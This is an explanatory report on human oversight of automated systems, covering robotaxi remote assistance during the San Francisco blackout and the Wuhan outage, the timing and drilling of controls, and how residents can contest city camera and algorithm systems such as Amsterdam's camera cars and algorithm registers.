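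Robotaxi companies' remote staff are trained and do a real job, so they may do better than the Mechanical Turk recruits, but they may feel the same pressure to be quick. In its letter to Senator Markey (2026), Waymo states that it measures their performance by correctness and handling time, and that it immediately withdraws their certification after a mistake until they have retrained. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that throughput measures not harm the careers of workers who override a system. Under that recommendation, a worker should not be penalized for taking an extra minute to look under a car.

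None of these experiments tested a traffic signal or a robotaxi, so they support the need to test human oversight more than they support any estimate of how often it would fail in the street.

### Giving people less to watch

Designers can respond to Bainbridge by changing the job so that workers don't have to watch continuously. Waymo's remote assistance staff answer requests for help from its cars rather than monitoring them all the time. A car sends a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and the worker usually answers within seconds and moves on to another car. This largely avoids the half-hour limit on attention, but it relies on the car to recognise when it needs help, which the Cruise car failed to do in 2023.

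Requesting advice earlier can also help. If a car travelling at 40 km/h detects a dark traffic signal 200 metres ahead and requests advice immediately, the worker has 18 seconds to respond before the car reaches the junction. If the car requests advice only at the stop line, it holds up the traffic behind it while the worker decides.

Training works best when people practise what they will have to do. The University of York points out that people may perform even a familiar action badly if they now seldom do it. Waymo recertifies its remote staff every six months and trains them with recordings of real events. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overseers should practise on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, because they may go weeks without encountering an error in ordinary work.

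An automatic fallback is the strongest of these replies, because it protects people even if nobody responds. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck whose request goes unanswered will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, a robotaxi company, monitors its remote staff's workload and makes fewer cars available if it gets too high. Both companies are describing their own systems. A truck on a freeway is also more likely to have a hard shoulder to stop on than a taxi downtown.

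### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it could go, and waited until they did. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

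The main records are Waymo's filing with California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026) and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services. The times in Waymo's account are approximate.

| Time | Waymo's account | The city's records |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Cars begin to meet dark signals, with no notable problems | |
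| 2:18 pm | | Firefighters go to the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 3 pm | Some cars start returning to depots because Waymo's own buildings have lost power | Dispatchers begin calling Waymo's emergency line |
| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and replies slow down | |
| 5:14 pm | | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo. Staff call Waymo at 5:28 |
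| 5:32 pm | | Crews go to another fire, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 pm | | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a car blocking a street near that fire, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and hurries to park cars or recall them | Staff call again about the ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 6–8 pm | | Reports of Waymo trouble reach their peak |

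Dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's line, on a day when 911 calls were about 40% above average. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed one public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. City staff were too busy to record everything, so the real numbers are probably higher.

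Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area. It says congestion or other drivers caused some of these, and that more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to fetch the car. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts at least 63 such cases. It also reports that Waymo declined at a March hearing to disclose how long stopped cars had obstructed traffic. The total number of stops gives little idea of the harm, because a two-minute stop and a two-hour stop each count once.

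Waymo attributes the trouble to the surge in requests at about 5 p.m. The surge could explain the ambulance and the second fire, but not the car that blocked firefighters at the substation nearly three hours earlier. Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had known about dark traffic signals since noon. It suspended the service 55 minutes after the surge, but this did not free the cars already waiting.

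### What changed afterwards

Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so its staff can act earlier. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which tells the cars there to expect dark signals. A company director told the hearing that cars in such an area don't need to contact remote staff about dark signals (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also reported more training for emergency-line staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

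Marking an area replaces hundreds of human decisions with one. This is sensible in a power cut, because the answer is usually the same at every junction. But police may be directing traffic at some junctions, as they were that evening. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company issued a recall in November 2026, carried out through a software update, partly because its cars had trouble with junctions that people control by hand. A blackout drill should therefore include some junctions where an officer is directing traffic.

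California's new reports on immobilised vehicles would leave out more than 96% of the stops in San Francisco that night, however long they lasted. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV counts a vehicle as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or a human has to drive it. The utilities regulator's measure includes shorter stops, but Waymo releases those figures only when it chooses to.

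### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Waymo (2026) gives the clearest public figures on staffing. In February it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. Roughly half the staff work in the Philippines, while a team in the United States handles collisions and calls from the police. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) shows that Waymo's fleet had grown by June. With almost 4,000 cars, the same 70 people would have about 57 each, but Waymo may have hired more.

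The ratio is a poor guide to capacity unless we know how often the cars request help. All seven companies that Senator Markey asked, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to disclose this. Waymo said that requests per mile have fallen and that its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers. Both would let one person support more cars on an ordinary day, but they don't help much when hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once.

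The senator's report focuses more on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the worker. Waymo's median is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. That difference could matter if someone were steering remotely, as Tesla's staff can at up to 10 mph. For a car waiting for permission to cross a junction, an extra tenth of a second matters little compared with several minutes in a queue.

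### Sixty cars and twelve staff

In a simplified example, 60 cars ask for help at the same moment, 12 people are on duty, and each case takes two minutes. The staff handle the cars in five groups of 12. The last group waits in the queue for eight minutes before anyone starts on it, and drives off two minutes later.

| Requests | Staff | Average wait | Longest wait | Last car cleared | Total time that cars stand still |
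|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 4 min | 8 min | 10 min | 6 hours |
| 60 | 24 | 1.6 min | 4 min | 6 min | 3 hours 36 min |
| 30 | 12 | 1.6 min | 4 min | 6 min | 1 hour 48 min |
| 30 | 24 | 0.4 min | 2 min | 4 min | 1 hour 12 min |

Doubling the staff and halving the requests shorten the waits equally, but halving the requests also keeps 30 cars moving, so traffic is delayed half as much. It is probably cheaper too, provided those cars can drive safely without help. If they can't, the company has shortened the queue but increased the risk of collisions.

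Twelve people who each take two minutes per case can handle six requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute during a power cut, the backlog grows by two a minute, and after 55 minutes 110 cars are waiting. The next car to request help will wait about 18 minutes. If the company then suspends its service and requests drop to three a minute, the backlog takes about another 37 minutes to clear. These numbers are invented, but they show how trouble can continue well after a suspension, as it did in San Francisco.

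If an early warning lets the company act after ten minutes, only 20 cars are waiting, and the queue clears in under seven minutes. Four extra staff from the start would have prevented the queue.

The calculation assumes that a car can leave as soon as it gets an answer. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking each other, so staff may need to free particular cars first. If staff answer the oldest request first, they could spend two minutes on a car that is still blocked in while a car in front of an ambulance waits for an answer.

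### Wuhan

The next big stoppage came on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan in central China. More staff would probably not have prevented it. Reuters (2026) cites a traffic police officer who put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the cars from behind.

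*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang Zhen, 2026) describes how passenger Lu Guanggu's car halted on an elevated ring road. He called customer service repeatedly and got no answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message attributed the stop to a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded, and the 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

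Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. If so, the cars lost contact with the people who could help them just when they all needed help. Zhu said the cars should have been able to pull over by themselves. Waymo and Zoox say their cars can do this without a connection. A regulator could check this by disconnecting some of them.

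Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and told cities to review safety, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). They had resumed issuing licences by late July, but neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause of the outage (The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026)). Other cities therefore can't easily check whether their fleets have the same weakness.

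Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the Waymos that ran out of power on 4 July blocked traffic for hours. Remote staff can't guide a car with a flat battery to the kerb, so a company has to monitor charge across its fleet and send cars back to the depot before their batteries run out.

### Four times to measure

A test of a control should use a clock, and it should time each step separately, because the remedies differ.

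| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | The problem begins | Someone able to act knows about it | A guard misses a false alert among hundreds of real ones |
| Time to find the control | They decide to act | They reach a control that works | A driver behind a stuck taxi can think of no number but 911 |
| Time to take effect | They use the control | The danger or obstruction is gone | A dispatcher is still on hold 21 minutes after the first message to avoid the area |
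| Time to return to normal | The problem ends | Normal operation resumes, with no temporary setting left behind | Nobody removes the blackout marking, and cars treat the area as dark the next day |

The time it takes to notice a problem, find the control and stop the machine must be shorter than the time before someone gets hurt. Suppose a delivery robot in a station is six metres from the top of a staircase and moving at one metre per second. A passer-by takes two seconds to notice and three to find the stop button, and the robot needs two more to halt. The total is seven seconds, so the robot goes over the edge. A bigger button might save a second, but a sensor that detects the stairs would be better.

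An average response time can hide serious delays. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars get an answer within seconds on average. If 9,900 requests took five seconds each and 100 took 20 minutes, the average would be only 17 seconds. A buyer should also ask for response times for the slowest 1% of requests and for the busiest hour of the year. California's 30-second limit for calls from emergency officials is more useful than an average because it applies to each call.

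For decisions such as camera alerts, testers also need to count errors. They can insert known mistakes into the staff's ordinary work, then record how many the staff catch and how many correct decisions they overrule. Article 14 requires overseers to stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine, but this requirement means little until someone has measured that tendency.

### Testing with strangers and disabled people

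People who have never seen the system should test any control that a passer-by may need to use, and nobody should tell them that there is a button to look for. The engineer who designed the control is a poor tester because she already knows where it is. Small groups can miss a serious problem. If one person in ten can't find the control, a test with 20 people has a 12% chance of including nobody who would fail to find it. Testing 44 people reduces that chance to about 1%.

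Disabled people should take part in every test, and testers should report disabled participants' results separately. If 18 of 20 participants succeed and the two who fail are the only wheelchair users, a 90% pass rate is misleading. A deaf passenger can't use a voice link, and a blind passenger can't read instructions on a screen. Waymo tells riders in a stalled car to stay seated with their seatbelts on, but lets them leave if they judge it best. A blind rider at a dark junction would need someone to describe the traffic outside to make that judgment, at a time when support staff may be busiest.

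Testers should also try the control in the conditions where people will need it, such as at night, in heavy rain, with gloves on or while holding a child. People can't call a telephone number if their phone battery has died, and many batteries may be dead after several hours without electricity.

### Buttons that change nothing

Some controls pass the first part of the test but fail because they do nothing. Almost anyone can find the button at a pedestrian crossing and knows what it is for. In 2004, the New York Times reported, using city figures, that more than 2,500 of New York's 3,250 walk buttons had no effect. The city had deactivated most of them long before, when computers took over the timing of the signals, but people kept pressing them. The number will have changed since then.

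A fixed cycle with a walk phase may serve pedestrians well without a button, but leaving in place a button that does nothing causes harm. Someone who presses it and waits believes she has made a request, so she may not think to ask the city for a shorter wait. Once people learn that one button does nothing, they may also stop using those that work.

To test whether a crossing button changes the wait, an inspector presses it in every second signal cycle over one afternoon, 30 times in all and always at the same point in the cycle, and compares the waits with those in the cycles when nobody pressed it. If they don't differ, the city should connect the button, remove it or explain on a label when it works. Some buttons affect the signal only at night or when traffic is light, so a test on one afternoon may miss their effect. Others start a sound or vibration for blind pedestrians without changing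 the timing, and the city should keep those and label them accordingly.

An operator can create the same illusion with more advanced systems. A "report a problem" button on a robot is no better than a dead walk button if nobody reads the reports.

### Drills under load

A control that works in normal conditions may fail when many people need it at once. San Francisco asked the regulator to make robotaxi companies test their emergency plans with public agencies, through discussion exercises and, if a city requests them, road exercises. The city had reason to worry even before the power cut. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's emergency line and got an effective response only after the mayor sent a text message.

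Most of a drill can take place without blocking a street. A company could replay the requests from 20 December to its staff, at twice the volume, while city dispatchers call the emergency line about an imaginary ambulance. The dispatchers would time how long the company takes to answer, and the company would check how soon its new alert goes off. A smaller exercise with real cars on closed roads could then cover parts that can't be tested with a replay, including whether a car finds somewhere to pull over when others have taken the obvious places.

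Drills should combine failures, because real emergencies do. The power cut that darkened the traffic signals also hit Waymo's buildings, so the company had more cars to recall while some of its depots were affected. An earthquake could break the mobile network as well. During the drill, the organisers should cut the link to remote staff and see what the cars do.

People perform better when they expect a test, so some drills should be unannounced. The person running a drill needs a way to call it off if a real emergency starts. The results should not count against individual workers, who would otherwise learn to clear the queue quickly instead of carefully.

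San Francisco also wants companies to update their plans as their fleets grow. A company that passes a drill with 800 cars has not shown that it could cope with 1,600, since twice as many may need help at once. The regulator could require a drill at the new size before approving each large expansion, with the slowest response times published alongside the average.

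## Giving people ways to question and change automated behaviour

Drills can show whether a control works in time, but they don't help someone who objects to what a system does when nothing has broken and nobody is in danger. That person may want an explanation or a different rule without wanting to stop the system.

DutchNews (2024) reported that several Dutch cities were testing street cameras with violence-detection software, which also sent alerts about harmless activity such as children playing. Rotterdam's police had begun a three-month trial on 25 cameras. Suppose one such camera overlooks a square next to a primary school. A woman who collects her grandson there has twice seen police arrive and question boys who were only play-fighting. She would like the camera to stay because she remembers a real fight in the square last winter. But she wants to know why the police keep coming,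 and she wants somebody to look at the images before sending a patrol. Switching off the software would end the visits, but it would also remove protection she values and wouldn't tell her why the police came.

*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) draws on a useful distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. "The software reacted to raised arms and quick movements" explains an alert, but it doesn't justify sending officers to a group of nine-year-olds or watching this square instead of another. The woman needs both, because she can't tell just from how the software works whether the city has a good case for using it. In Amsterdam, the researchers found less interest in justifications than in explanations.

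### One complaint about a street camera

A complaint like hers has to get through five steps before it changes anything.

She first has to know that the software exists. If the officers tell her they "had a report", she may blame a neighbour. People also form wrong beliefs about systems they can see. Amsterdam residents and civic groups thought the cars that check parking were recording people's likenesses, but city staff said they were not.

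Next, she has to find out what the software did. The recording shows other people's children, so the city can't simply hand it over. Technical measures may not help her either, since even specialists misread them. One civil servant told Alfrink and colleagues that coworkers had discussed a score of 0.8 for "intersection over union" as if it meant 80% accuracy. The score measures how well a box drawn by the software fits around an object, not how often the software mistakes a game for a fight. It is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of the same size score 0.8 if one is shifted sideways by a ninth of its width.

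The third step, finding a place to object, is often the easiest. Amsterdam has a central telephone number for any problem. Staff there didn't want a separate line for "digital matters" because residents can't be expected to know which problems involve an algorithm.

Then somebody with enough power has to answer. In this case, the call might go from the district office to the police, the control room and finally the vendor. The vendor's engineer can explain the alerts but can't decide when a patrol goes out, while the police commander can make that decision but can't explain the alerts. Some of Amsterdam's development teams answer residents' emails themselves, although colleagues think other departments should.

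Lastly, the answer has to lead to a change in how the system is set up, such as a higher alert threshold after school or a human check before every patrol. The policy may have to change before the software can. If a supplier runs the system, the city may also have to wait for the next tender, because its contracts typically last three years and it can't always add requirements before then.

Most potential complaints are probably lost at the first step, because nobody knows there is anything to complain about. Many of the complaints people do make seem to be lost between the fourth step and the fifth. Amsterdam's staff said that the city often receives the signal but doesn't act on it adequately. This evidence comes from interviews, not from a count of complaints. If half of the remaining complaints were lost at each step, only one in 32 would change the system.

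Parking fines in Amsterdam are much easier to question. A camera car reads the number plate and checks it against a national register. If the driver hasn't paid within five minutes of the scan, a human inspector checks four photographs for a good excuse, such as unloading, and can send a colleague on a scooter if in doubt. The driver has six weeks to appeal and, according to TU Delft's *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology*, can view the photographs online before deciding whether to do so. The website hides bystanders and other number plates.

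The fine is a better starting point because it arrives by post, has a deadline and a judge can review it, whereas the woman in the square never receives a decision she could appeal.

### The camera-car study

Alfrink and colleagues wanted to know what would stop a city from making such systems contestable. They made a film lasting just under two minutes about an imaginary camera car that finds rubbish in the street and directs the collection lorries. They showed a rough version to seven experts, revised it, and then interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI, each for about 30 to 45 minutes.

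In the film, three things go wrong. People feel spied on and use the street less, the software wrongly classifies someone's belongings as rubbish, and its predictions become outdated, so rubbish piles up where no lorry goes. Residents read an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and get a decision. The city then labels the car with its purpose and discards personal data before sending the pictures. It also has a person check each item the software classifies as rubbish, and retrains the software regularly.

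The staff were broadly sympathetic but described 13 obstacles, including a lack of time, fragmented departments and officials who don't understand the technology. Some thought the film assumed an unusually assertive resident and an official with time to listen. One complained that the city treats people who object as a nuisance, when ten similar complaints should prompt it to check whether something is wrong.

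Staff pointed out that when a system is used for enforcement, the law already requires a human to review its decisions. Alfrink and colleagues conclude that Amsterdam does this more to comply with the law than to control quality. A reviewer who rejects a bad parking fine protects that driver, but the same error will recur unless someone also corrects the software. The city's reviewers can report faults through a system that developers use, but residents can't report faults there directly. The city also had no arrangement for using residents' corrections to retrain its models.

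From the interviews, the researchers derived five loops through which people could change a public system:

| Loop | What people can contest | Example in the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single decision | The woman disputes one police visit |
| 2 | The development of the system | Parents try out the software before launch |
| 3 | The policy behind it | Residents debate whether cameras should look for violence at all |
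| 4 | A fault that shows up in many appeals, which developers then correct | Ten complaints about children lead to retraining |
| 5 | A policy that many appeals call into question | The council sees the same complaints and changes the rules for patrols |

Cities concentrate on the first two. The last two are similar to Herrmann's advice to treat repeated interventions as a sign that a system needs reconfiguring, but they rely on complaints from people who have no controls for the system.

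The researchers also object that studies of public AI almost always focus on direct participation, "as if we have given up on representative modes of democracy". A resident who joins a workshop speaks only for herself, and voters can't remove her if they dislike the result. Elected councillors can set rules for every system the city runs, but they often don't know enough to question a particular system. Amsterdam had no routine for updating software after an election, so a system could keep applying the previous council's priorities.

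All 17 participants in the study were civil servants, and ten of them worked in innovation and research, where they mostly dealt with pilot projects. They responded to a short film they had just seen. The results are therefore better evidence of where city staff run into difficulty than of how residents would use a better process.

### A framework and its nearest field trial

The film drew on *Contestable AI by Design*, a framework the researchers had earlier built from a review of published work. The framework defines a contestable system as one that is open to human intervention throughout its life and has an established procedure between the people it affects and the people who control it.

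The framework has five features for the system: safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls over its decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine it. Its six practices for developers include testing before and after launch, inviting disagreement during design, and accepting oversight by third parties. Alfrink and colleagues said in 2023 that nobody had validated it. A later thesis, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, covers three cases in Amsterdam (electric-car charging, camera cars and software for estimating fraud risk) and finds that residents and experts see transparency differently.

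No field trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have followed residents' complaints about a live system through to a rule change. The closest example is an Amsterdam project on a vehicle that scans the street for objects such as building containers. ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) describes a survey of 862 people, a focus group of about 40 and a panel of 15 that included critics of AI. The city set aside €30,000 for the process and required bidders for the AI contract to support it.

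The panel's work led to changes in how long the city keeps data, how people can recognise the vehicle, and when and where it scans. The team recorded participants' concerns in their own words and linked them to design decisions, or explained why it had refused a request. But some people felt the process was slowing the project down.

City of Amsterdam (2024) describes what appears to be the same project, with a bicycle as the vehicle. It mentions ten residents and representatives of five research institutions at the first meeting, which may explain ECNL's figure of 15. The panel may have understood the bicycle's purpose well, but in a street experiment that July, many people were not fully aware of what it was for, and most people in the street had never heard of the panel.

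Both accounts are favourable, but both come from organisations with a stake in the result. The city was testing a method that ECNL had helped to write. The project took place mostly before launch, so it tested the second loop but largely left out the other four. *Values?* (2024), an ethnographic study of a police AI camera, concludes that designing with public values in mind does not guarantee that those values will be protected in practice.

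### Signs in the street

Digital Trust for Places and Routines (DTPR) is an open standard for signs about technology in public places. Each sign has hexagonal icons that show what the technology is for and who is responsible for it, and a QR code that leads to a page about the data and a way to send comments. The signs address the first three of the five steps.

Washington, DC's transport department tried the signs on a project that used cameras to improve safety for pedestrians and cyclists. *Deploying Digital Trust for Places and Routines (DTPR) in DC* (Farra and Lu, 2023) reports that 16 signs at six locations brought over 700 visitors to the web pages between late October and mid-January, or about nine a day. About a fifth of the visitors clicked for more detail, just over a tenth answered a short survey, and none sent an email.

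Before the permanent signs went up, staff also watched how passers-by reacted to a sign:

| Place | People observed | Didn't notice the sign | Noticed but walked on | Stopped to look | Opened the web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida and Georgia Avenues | 196 | 86% | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| A street festival | 120 | 63% | 18% | 13% | 6% |
| 1st and L Streets | 356 | 91% | 8% | 1% | 0% |

The festival did best, probably because people had time and staff ran a stall with a hopscotch game. At the two ordinary sites, almost everyone walked past. Farra and Lu caution that there were too few observations for firm conclusions. They work for Helpful Places, the company that looks after the standard, so they had little reason to understate the figures.

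The signs had another benefit. To fill them in, the city had to ask each vendor what data it collected and how long it kept the data, and staff found the standard a useful checklist. Asking these questions also better prepares a city to answer residents who raise them.

The timing of the signs may matter more than the design of their icons. City of Boston's *Digital Trust for Places and Routines* describes the signs as a way to start conversations about what technology people do and don't want, but a sign put up when the camera is already working comes late for that. Farra and Lu recommend putting signs up before the equipment. City of Calgary's *Digital Trust for Places & Routines (DTPR) Pilot* goes further and describes a plan to place signs, from early 2026, in areas where the city is only considering the technology and where people could object before it has bought anything.

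### Public registers of algorithms

A register lets people look up a system without going to where it is installed. Amsterdam and Helsinki created the first city registers. The City of Helsinki promised in *Helsinki and Amsterdam first cities in the world* that people could use its register to give feedback and so have influence.

The Dutch government runs a national Algorithm Register with 1,432 entries. Amsterdam merged its own register into it in January 2025, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). One Amsterdam entry describes a system for counting pedestrians to prevent dangerous crowding, and lists it as out of use. That information could reassure someone who sees a sensor the city hasn't yet taken down.

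Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands, including officials who fill in the registers and watchdogs who are supposed to use them. Public bodies disclosed their algorithms selectively, and the watchdogs didn't find the registers useful. But having to write an entry may make officials more careful. Nieuwenhuizen concludes that the registers are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the public bodies but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency.

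Even a city acting in good faith may struggle to compile a complete list of algorithms. Cities Today reports that Douwe Schmidt, a data ethicist at the City of Amsterdam, told a webinar that there were "a lot of hidden algorithms in the city" and that finding them all was a challenge.

The woman in the square would need a register with a map to find the camera without knowing the name of the software. She would also benefit from seeing what happened to earlier complaints. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rules that changed as a result, together with a duty to respond to substantial points within a set time. If five other people had already complained about patrols after school, she would have a stronger case, and the council would have difficulty treating her complaint as a one-off.

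### The Deliberative Audit Method

Mushkani's Right-to-Override, with its three levels of authority to pause a system, comes with a procedure for finding problems before anyone needs a pause. The Deliberative Audit Method brings community organisations into four kinds of exercise. Applied to the camera in the square, it might work like this:

1. **Walkthrough before launch.** Operators and local groups go through past records and maps of the area. A teacher could point out that the square fills with children at half past three.
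2. **Trial without actuation.** The software runs and logs its alerts, but no patrol receives them. Staff compare each alert with the recording.
3. **Tabletop exercise.** Police, operators and residents act out an incident on paper and agree who decides, on what evidence and how quickly.
4. **Review after an incident.** The operator records what happened, who was affected and what caused it, including organisational causes, then publishes a report and tracks the corrections until they are complete.

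Suppose the trial produces 60 alerts in two weeks and only three show a real fight. The city then knows that 95% of the alerts are false before an officer has questioned any children. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each recording, checking all 60 takes half an hour, so the woman's request would require little work.

A trial without actuation still burdens people who object to the camera itself, because it records them just as the live system would. It also can't show how children or their parents react to a patrol.

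After the exercises, a city official decides whether to go ahead and publishes a notice with the reasons. One of Mushkani's worksheets has a space for dissent, which is valuable because an agreed summary can easily leave out the one person who predicted the problem. The reviews are "blameless", meaning they look for causes instead of culprits. Staff are more likely to be open in such a review, but a parent who wants an apology may find it evasive, so the city should answer her separately.

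The method has had little testing. Mushkani's steering group rehearsed parts of it and commented on the worksheets, but only for simulated systems. No city has reported using it on a live system. The underlying practices are more familiar. For example, engineers commonly run new software alongside the old before they rely on it. Tests are still needed to show whether involving residents uncovers problems that engineers would have missed.

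*The urban right to AI* links such checkpoints to clauses in purchasing contracts. A city would need these clauses because a vendor with a fixed three-year contract has little reason to hold a second trial if the first goes badly.

### The silence of the chips

Some people don't want a camera to observe them at all, and no better rule, explanation, appeal or workshop will satisfy them. In Amsterdam's focus group, some participants questioned whether the scanning vehicle should exist. ECNL credits the city with allowing this objection to be raised, but the project went ahead. People working to improve a system can treat refusal as just another design comment and respond with a clearer label.

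The European Commission's *Internet of Things* (2009), an action plan for connected objects, promised a debate on the "right to silence of the chips", the idea that people should be able to disconnect from their networked surroundings at any time. EDRi, a digital-rights group, called this one of the most important points in the plan in *'Right to the silence of the chips' in the new EC Communication* (2009). However, the Commission had committed only to a discussion, and EU law never gained a general right of this kind.

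The debate mostly concerned RFID tags, small chips that send out an identifying number when a radio reader signals them. Shops use them to track stock, and a tag left in a coat could identify its wearer to other readers. At first the only remedy was to permanently disable, or "kill", the tag after the sale, which also prevented later uses such as proof of purchase. In *The “silence of the chips” concept*, Rizza and Draetta (2014) favoured a tag that people could switch off and on again. By then Europe had standards for assessing the privacy risks of RFID and for signs about it. Critics called the idea of switching tags off obsolete because people could no longer erase their digital traces. Rizza and Draetta disagreed, and wanted designers to build the switch in from the start.

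An individual switch suits a tag in a coat, because the tag belongs to the person who bought the coat and switching it off affects nobody else. A street camera belongs to somebody else and records everyone in view, so one person can't switch it off just for herself.

Opting out is even harder with live facial recognition. The software measures each passing face and compares it with a list of wanted people. To exclude someone, it would have to recognise her, so she would have to let the police keep a record of her face, which is what she wanted to avoid. A badge that signalled cameras to ignore the wearer would avoid this, but wanted people would wear it too, and it would visibly mark everyone who had opted out.

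She could also take another route. If this adds six minutes each way on 220 working days, she spends 44 hours a year avoiding one camera, and she may find another on the detour.

Designers can give everyone some protection without asking who wants it. Amsterdam, for instance, has software that automatically blurs people in its street images. Blurring suits a vehicle used to find containers, but it can't protect people from a system whose purpose is to identify them. In that case, refusal has to be collective, with a community deciding that a place, a time of day or a whole technique is off limits.

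### What the law lets people refuse

The EU's AI Act contains such a collective refusal, a ban since February 2025 on police using live facial recognition in public places. Police may still use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. Even then, national law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it. In urgent cases, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser.

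None of this gives a passer-by a personal right to opt out. Under the EU's general data protection law, people can object when a public body uses their data for a public task, and the body must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. That could cover a council's camera. Police work comes under a separate directive with no equivalent right, so whether a passer-by can object depends partly on who runs the camera, and people on the pavement often can't tell.

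Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020, when it banned facial recognition by its own agencies and by private businesses in places open to the public. The ban on business use matters to passers-by because a shop's camera can identify them just as a police camera can.

Where the law is weaker, people have used other means. *Future-proofing the city* (Wernick and Artyushina, 2023) describes research showing that consumer law, lawsuits and activism helped limit facial recognition in Brazil. It also cites Giuseppe Mobilio's conclusion that European data protection law and the AI Act, then still a draft, didn't offer enough protection against police use.

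Collective refusal takes the system away from people who want it. In Amsterdam's survey, about 66% of respondents were positive about scanning cars. A majority vote would probably have kept the cars, leaving the minority no way to avoid them, while a ban would have imposed the minority's preference on the majority. The case for protecting a minority is stronger when the system identifies people than when it looks for containers, because a mistaken identification can lead to an arrest, and fear of arrest can keep people away from a protest.

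### Few people complain

An operator may reasonably ask why it should pay for these measures when hardly anyone complains. No one emailed in response to Washington's signs, and 58% of web survey respondents said the technology made them happy or very happy.

Nine out of ten people at one site hadn't noticed the sign, and people can't accept a system they haven't noticed. Amsterdam's staff said that residents who think the city never solves their problems are reluctant to contact it. Complaints could therefore rise after a city gets better at answering them, and a manager with a target to reduce them would mistake the increase for failure.

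A better measure would be a survey of people who haven't complained. Staff could stop 100 people in the square, tell them what the camera does, and ask whether it has ever affected them and whether they would know who to call.

### The people who complain are unrepresentative

Amsterdam's civil servants worried about "reporting inequality". Richer neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish, so they get a better service. The rubbish-detecting camera was partly meant to correct this. If the city changed the software whenever someone complained, it would give even more attention to the people who already got the most.

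Suppose a rich district has 100 problems and reports 1 in 5 of them, while a poor district has 200 and reports 1 in 20. The city receives 20 reports from the rich district and 10 from the poor one, although the poor one has twice as many problems. If inspectors check a random sample of streets, they can estimate the two reporting rates and correct for them.

The city can also treat a complaint as a sign of a possible wider problem, rather than counting it as a vote for change. When a well-connected parent reports false alerts outside one school, staff should check the cameras outside every other school. Some civil servants similarly argued that a change prompted by one person can still be right if it benefits most residents.

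Workshops, like civic boards, favour people with time and confidence. Amsterdam sometimes pays participants, and staff suggested going to festivals and community centres to reach more people. When the scan-bike panel disliked Microsoft Teams, the organisers switched to email and WhatsApp. These measures are sensible, but ten residents can't represent a city of 900,000, so a council should still make the larger decisions.

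### Consultation can be for show

A city can hold a workshop and then carry on with its project as planned, a practice sometimes called "ethics theatre". The participants have then spent their time making the project look legitimate.

Even a city acting in good faith may lack the money and staff to give everyone the conversation it promised, and may send most people a form letter instead. Spending the €30,000 that Amsterdam spent on one vehicle on each of the 1,432 entries in the Dutch register would cost about €43 million, not counting staff time. One civil servant compared the likely workload to that of freedom of information requests, where colleagues were two years behind.

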